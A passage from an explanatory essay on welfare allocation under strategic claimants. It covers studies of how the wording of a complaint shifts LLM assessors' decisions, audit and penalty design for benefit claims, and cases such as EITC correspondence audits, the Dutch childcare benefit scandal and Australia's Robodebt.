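Doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on these cases, but the comparison favors them because the researchers had selected cases where doctors didn't change their minds. The differences between models are more useful. MedGemma was the steadiest but also the least accurate on the original cases, so a hospital can't choose a model by steadiness or accuracy alone.

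Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than doctors did, and rewriting often made this worse. If a clinic used such a model to ration appointments, an anxious patient might get ahead of an equally ill patient who played down the same symptoms. But the study didn't rank patients against each other, so it can't show how often this would happen.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), a newer test, found much smaller effects of style. It used complaints from the same American database as Shin and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini were told to keep every fact while rewriting each complaint in 36 styles, which varied with the imagined writer's age, area, education and social class. The same two models and a third system, Jev, then decided whether the writer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Jev gives a probability for each option.

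Complaints written in older, better-educated and higher-class styles did slightly better, but in the final test of 1,000 complaints, the chance of getting money differed by at most half a percentage point between any two groups. Individual decisions were less stable, with two versions of the same complaint leading to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Two other language models audited the rewrites, and one judged that 3.3% had changed a fact that mattered, while the other judged that 11.7% had. Decisions were also unstable for rewrites that neither model had flagged.

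Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. For GPT-4o-mini, this removed 94% of the gap between education levels and 87% of the gap between social classes. But it reversed two of Jev's gaps, and it didn't make individual decisions more stable.

All three systems responded 49 to 387 times more strongly to facts than to style. Priest tested this by adding a documented bank error to some complaints and making the problem the writer's own fault in others. An honest complainant would want facts to matter more, but the systems saw only text and could not check whether the bank error had happened. A complainant would therefore gain far more from a convincing false fact than from polished writing.

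No gaming was observed in these experiments, since researchers wrote or commissioned every rewrite and no claimant stood to gain from it. The results show that wording can change a decision, but someone who applies only once can't exploit this without knowing which wording helps. An unpredictable change is still unfair to the person who gets the worse answer. If the system allows unlimited attempts, an applicant who keeps trying may eventually get a better decision by chance.

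GPT-5-mini is the newest general-purpose language model tested as an assessor in these studies, and stronger models were available by late 2026. Those may well be more consistent, but no model can verify a well-told story from a letter alone.

Designers can also give the model a narrower job. In *ALLMTS* (2026), a system for telephone triage, the model reads a nurse's notes and answers one question at a time from a clinical guideline. A fixed rule then turns the answers into a recommendation, and staff can see which answer decided the case. This leaves less room for tone to influence the result, but callers can learn which answers count, as they can with a questionnaire.

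### When people know a system is learning about them

Recommender systems, which choose songs or videos from a person's past behaviour, provide better evidence of how real users respond. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and studied how 750 people used it. Participants first listened as they normally would, and in a second session they saw one of three descriptions of how the system learned their tastes. Those who read that it relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used these buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it relied mainly on how long they listened.

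The researchers had told only half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. That group behaved differently from the rest on almost every measure, which suggests people weren't just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they had deliberately influenced recommendations on other platforms. Some ignored songs they liked so the system wouldn't offer too many similar ones, and others kept separate accounts for different moods.

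These listeners were mostly trying to help the system learn their tastes accurately. A claimant may instead want the system to overestimate her need, and she has much more at stake than a music listener. The experiment still shows that one sentence about what a system tracks can change how people behave, even when they don't want to deceive it. If Teresa's city introduced an assistant that judged need from its conversations with applicants, she might stop mentioning good news in case it lowered its estimate of her need. Her messages would all be true, but they would make her look worse off than she is.

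## Audits, verification and penalties

Someone can phone the bank to check whether the bank error in a complaint happened, which a language model can't tell. Teresa's city could also ask for her payslips, compare her stated income with tax records, or send an officer to see where the family sleeps. Checks cost money, so the city has to decide how many claims to check and which ones. It also has to decide what to do when a claim fails.

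### How often to check

Suppose a false claim brings in G dollars. The city checks a share p of claims, and anyone it catches loses the G dollars and pays a fine of F. A liar keeps G with probability 1 − p and pays F with probability p, so lying brings in (1 − p)G − pF on average. This is zero or less when

p ≥ G / (G + F).

If the subsidy is worth $1,000 and the fine is $1,000, the city must check half of all claims to deter lying. A fine of $4,000 lowers this to a fifth. With no fine, the city would have to check everyone, because a liar would risk only money he wasn't entitled to.

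The formula assumes that every check uncovers the truth, that people know how often the city checks, and that they care only about money. If a check exposes only 60% of lies, the city has to check a third of claims instead of a fifth. Guilt and the effort of inventing a story discourage lying, which reduces the share of claims the city has to check.

### When claimants can't pay the fine

Few families who need a rent subsidy have $4,000 to spare. If the city could collect at most $500 from Teresa, the $4,000 fine would deter her no more than a $500 one, and the city would have to check two thirds of claims. It could deduct the rest of the fine from her future benefits, but that money would come out of the family's food or rent. It could also ban her from the programme, but if she later qualified, the ban would be a deliberate exclusion error.

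Often the city can't recover the subsidy because the family has spent it. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies an agency that awards a prize, learns the truth about the winner afterwards, and can take back only part of the prize. Suppose it can take back 70%. A liar who wins keeps 30%, so people with little need will stay honest only if their chance of winning is at least 30% of the neediest applicants' chance. When there are many applicants, the best rule shortlists everyone whose need is above a threshold, adds about 30% of everyone else, and draws the winner at random from the list. The less the agency can recover, the closer this rule comes to an ordinary lottery.

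### Honest people who fail a check

Checks also go wrong. The tax record may belong to someone with the same name, or the officer may visit on a night when the family is away. Suppose 100,000 people claim the $1,000 subsidy honestly, and 5% of checks on honest people wrongly find a lie. If the city checks a fifth of these claimants, it penalises 1,000 innocent people.

The table shows what happens if the city always checks just enough claims to deter lying.

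| Fine | Share checked | Honest people who fail | Loss for each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5,000 | $1,000 | $5 million |
| $1,000 | 50% | 2,500 | $2,000 | $5 million |
| $4,000 | 20% | 1,000 | $5,000 | $5 million |
| $9,000 | 10% | 500 | $10,000 | $5 million |

Innocent people lose the same total in every row. With a harsher fine, fewer of them fail a check, but each one who does loses more. Taking $10,000 from one poor family probably does more harm than taking $1,000 from each of ten.

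*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) analyses the choice between detection and punishment. An organisation that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers the harshest penalty the law allows and as few checks as possible. A planner who takes that harm into account checks more and punishes less.

More auditing can also lower welfare. With a fine of $4,000, checking a fifth of claims removes the profit from lying. If the city checks half, it deters nobody else but penalises 2,500 innocent people rather than 1,000. At some point honest people stop applying. An eligible person stands to gain $1,000 or lose $4,000, so she does better not to apply once her chance of failing a check passes 20%. Many people would stop applying well before that because they couldn't afford to lose $4,000.

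Das, Yu and Zhang seem to disagree in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (AAAI 2026). They prove that higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help both the agency and total welfare. But in their model an honest person never fails a check, so harsher penalties never fall on honest people. Mistaken checks also make good rules harder to design, as Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) found in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* for people who report their own performance.

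### Whom to check

If the city has a single emergency flat, it doesn't need fines, because it can check the winning family's report. Suppose need runs from 0 to 100, every level is equally likely, and a check costs the city the equivalent of 8 points of need. If the city always checked the family that reported the greatest need and gave it the flat only if the report was true, nobody would gain by lying. But when every family reports low need, the check costs more than the city could gain by finding the neediest one.

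*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) shows that the best rule picks a "favoured" applicant in advance. Suppose a city is allocating one flat and sets the threshold at 40. If no other family reports a need above 40, the favoured family gets the flat without a check. Otherwise the city checks whichever family reports the greatest need and gives it the flat if its report is true. No family can gain by lying. The other families can win only by passing a check, and so can the favoured family when another family reports a need above 40. When none does, the favoured family wins whatever it reports.

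The threshold is 40 because checking and not checking give the same result at that point. An unchecked favoured family has an average need of 50. If its strongest rival has a need of 40, checking and then giving the flat to the needier of the two helps a family with an average need of 58, and subtracting 8 for the check leaves 50.

Ben-Porath and colleagues find that the city should tend to favour a family if checking it is expensive, if the city expects it to be needy, or if the city is already fairly sure how needy it is. This saves money but would be awkward to defend in public. For example, a refugee family might get the flat unchecked because its records are abroad.

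Erlanson and Kleiner (2024), in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, show that when the city has too many prizes to check every winner, it should hand out some of them by lottery. Teresa's city has 1,000 subsidies and 3,000 applicants. Suppose it can make only 600 checks and can't fine anyone. Under their condition for honesty, it can give about 692 subsidies to the people who report the greatest need and check 600 of those people at random. A liar who gets into this group has a 13% chance of escaping a check. The other 308 subsidies go by lottery to the remaining 2,308 applicants, who each have the same 13% chance of winning, so lying gains them nothing. With 800 checks, the lottery would shrink to about 143 subsidies. Unlike the lotteries near a cutoff described earlier, this one includes people with hardly any need.

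How an agency divides a resource also affects how much it has to check. *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (2026) considers claims that have a documented part and an extra part that is costly to verify. Among rules that share out everything, treat equal claims equally and give nobody more than they claim, it finds that equal division up to a common cap costs the least to enforce. In the earlier example of 30 hours of home care, the cap was 12 hours. Someone who has already documented a claim for 12 hours gets nothing more by adding to it, so the agency doesn't need to check the addition. If the agency divided the hours in proportion to claims, claiming extra hours would get that person more care.

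### Checking the answers behind a score

Most need scores combine facts from an agency's own records with people's answers to questions. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2021) studies an agency that publishes such a scoring formula and can audit a limited number of people. Without audits, the agency can guarantee honesty only by ignoring the answers.

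When everyone above a fixed cutoff gets help, the best audit policy is to exempt anyone whose records alone show that they qualify, and give everyone else who passed the same chance of being checked. Every lie that gets a person over the cutoff is worth the same, so if the agency checked some of these lies less often than others, people would tell those instead.

Auditing is harder when the number of subsidies is fixed. If the 1,000 highest scores win, the value of a lie depends on what everyone else reports. Exaggerating helps applicants whose honest scores would usually lose much more than those whose honest scores would usually win. When the agency catches a liar, the subsidy also passes to the next person in line, which changes the odds for everybody near the cutoff. Estornell and colleagues prove that finding the best audit policy is NP-hard even with four applicants. Checking winners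 at random is a reasonable substitute. If the fine is as large as the subsidy, checking half of the winners keeps everyone honest, as in the basic formula. With fewer checks, random auditing can perform much worse than the best policy.

When the number of audits is fixed, each liar is less likely to be checked as more people lie. Das and colleagues therefore design audits for the worst pattern of reporting that people might settle into. One of their examples is Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets.

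Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit that pays $1,000 or $2,000, and half qualify for each rate. Anyone caught falsely claiming the higher rate loses $4,000 in total. The agency can make 200 checks and uses them all on higher-rate claims.

| | Higher-rate claims | Share checked | Average payoff from lying | Payoff from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 500 | 40% | $400 | $1,000 |
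| Everyone claims the higher rate | 1,000 | 20% | $1,200 | $1,000 |

Each person has reason to be honest if others are, and to lie if everyone else does. With slightly more than 250 checks, people would have no reason to lie even if everyone else did. An agency that finds few false claims might make a serious mistake by concluding that it can safely cut its audits.

The designers in earlier sections gave less weight to signals that people can easily fake. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti let a designer choose the weights and the audits together, so a useful signal can keep its weight if audits deter people from faking it. In their example, a loan applicant can raise her score by earning a credential, which costs 0.6, or by overstating her assets, which costs 0.2 plus a penalty of 2 if she is caught. If the lender detects 5% of false statements, overstating assets costs 0.3 on average, so she lies.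 If it detects 40%, the average cost of lying rises to 1.0, so she earns the credential.

In an aid programme, checking for hidden earnings could lead some people to give up evening shifts instead of declaring the income, because the honest way to raise a need score is to become needier.

Checks on different signals, like the weights in a score, have to be set together, or people will switch to faking whatever the agency doesn't check. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that choosing which signals to check is NP-hard when the number of inspections is capped and different people can fake different combinations of signals. They also find that the best audit rate may allow some gaming, because deterring the people with least to lose can cost more than it saves. In welfare, the people with least to lose may well be those who can't pay a fine.

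### What happened when the IRS asked parents for proof

Parents who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit for a child must have lived with that child for more than half the year. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) often can't confirm this from its records. For the tax years 2003 to 2005, the IRS asked 25,000 claimants a year to prove it. In the first year, it picked them at random from claimants whose child's residence it couldn't verify, and withheld the credit until it had accepted their documents.

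The IRS (2005) estimated that in the first year the requirement deterred $2.9 million to $3.3 million of erroneous claims, as well as $1.1 million to $1.4 million of claims by eligible people. Roughly a quarter to a third of the money that people stopped claiming was thus money they were entitled to. The estimates rely largely on a survey, and *Earned Income Tax Credit* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the IRS hadn't fully documented its tests or its plans for evaluating them.

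By the third year, the IRS had a better algorithm for choosing whom to ask for documents. The IRS (2008) estimates that 13 to 16% of the people it selected this way were ineligible and decided not to claim. It rejected more than half of the claims it received from the others. With the new algorithm, the IRS asked far fewer eligible parents for documents, but it also found far fewer ineligible ones.

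Some of the parents who failed may have been eligible, and others may have made an honest mistake. Niskanen Center's *Disentangling In-Work and Child Tax Credits to Address Improper Payments* points out that children often move between homes during the year, and that unmarried parents may disagree about how long a child lived with each of them. Some parents do deliberately shift a child between tax returns to get more money.

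*The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) examines what happened to people after the IRS audited their Earned Income Tax Credit claims by post. The IRS normally audits the claims that look riskiest, so the researchers used partly random features of the selection process to find similar people it hadn't audited. The IRS often refused the credit because people hadn't replied or had sent too little evidence. In later years, audited people were less likely to claim the credit or to file a tax return.

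Most of the claims that disappeared seem to have been ones the IRS might have flagged again. Other taxpayers also became more likely to claim the same children, so Guyton and colleagues suggest that some of the children had always been eligible on someone else's return. These findings suggest that the audits stopped many claims by the wrong person. But people who don't answer a letter may be lying, or they may have moved house or not understood it. For the 2018 tax year, 28,000 of the credit audits the IRS closed (12%) changed nothing, according to Procedurally Taxing's *How Did We Get Here*. Its author was surprised that there were any, because so few people reply.

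### Matching records and visiting homes

An agency can also compare claims with records it already holds, which costs little and doesn't require claimants to find documents. The American tax returns described earlier suggest that this deters misreporting, because only the self-employed, who have no employer to report their pay, bunched at the income where the credit peaks.

Finding a mismatch doesn't establish who is right. TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, reports that the IRS has no legal power to correct certain mismatched incomes automatically. It has to audit each return, so it doesn't address most of the income errors it identifies. For the 2018 tax year, TIGTA also found 187,523 children who appeared on more than one claim, and estimated that people had received over $331.6 million for children they weren't entitled to claim.

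Home visits can reveal things that aren't in any database, such as a motorbike in the yard. They seem better at catching false statements than at preventing them. Many Mexican applicants who owned a car denied it even though their homes might be visited, perhaps because they didn't expect a visit or thought they could hide the car. But neither the Mexican study nor the Indonesian one, in which officials retested applicants at home, shows how many more people would have lied without visits.

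### When officials treat a mismatch as fraud

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents on childcare benefit as fraudsters. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, or had left a signature off a form, the office could reclaim the benefit for the whole year. A family that had received €10,000 and couldn't account for €500 of its own share might have to repay the full €10,000. Officials also decided that many parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence and denied them payment plans, and some families lost their homes.

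Under the basic formula, a penalty this harsh is efficient. If a false statement gains someone €500 and costs them €10,000 when they get caught, checking 5% of claims is enough to deter it. But the formula applies only to people who choose to lie. People who had misplaced a receipt got the same penalty, though it couldn't deter them from making that mistake.

The tax office used a model to choose which applications its staff should examine, and the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Staff didn't learn why the model had flagged a particular family. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

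Das and colleagues suggest that agencies could use AI to flag a limited number of applicants for human audits, instead of letting it decide who gets benefits. The Dutch system did much the same, so human review isn't enough protection if the reviewer sees only that a computer flagged the family as suspicious. Estornell and colleagues use "suspicious" more narrowly, for someone who could have gained by lying. Nationality matters in that test only if it affects the payment.

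Australia's Robodebt scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had told the benefits agency. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported earning nothing. The scheme would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she was out of work. The agency would then ask her to explain the difference and, if she couldn't, demand money back.

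The scheme began in 2015. In November 2019, the government conceded in court that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaged income alone. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

The earlier example assumed that 5% of honest people would fail a check at random, but Robodebt's mistakes fell mainly on people with irregular work. For them, averaging income could give the wrong result almost every time. A low average error rate could hide this problem because people with steady incomes would pass. Automation also made it easier to send more letters, while each person who received one still had to find old payslips.

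### Checking a claim or scoring a profile

A city can use the same bank records to check what Teresa says or to build a passive score of her need. Suppose she reports an income of $1,400 a month, and her account shows deposits of $1,900. If the city is checking her form, it can ask about the difference, and she can show that $500 was a loan from her sister. If the deposits instead go into a score with a thousand other signals, she has no statement to defend. She can't have the bank record corrected either, because the record is accurate and the mistake is in what the model inferred from it.

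Checking also lets the city keep using self-reports, which can be more informative about need than passive signals. In the earlier invented comparison, if checks removed half of the variation gaming added, the share of need that the self-report explained would rise from 0.44 to 0.57, three times the share the passive score explained. The city would need bank records only from the people it checked, whereas a passive score requires data on everyone.

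Not every claim can be checked against a record. A bank can confirm a deposit, for example, but an auditor has no comparable record of a caller's pain. Audits that look for exaggeration also miss people who hide their problems.

Robodebt also began with a specific statement and a specific mismatch, so in principle people had something to contest. But many had to prove what they had earned years earlier, sometimes at a firm that no longer existed. The agency could have asked employers for the fortnightly figures before claiming that anyone owed money.
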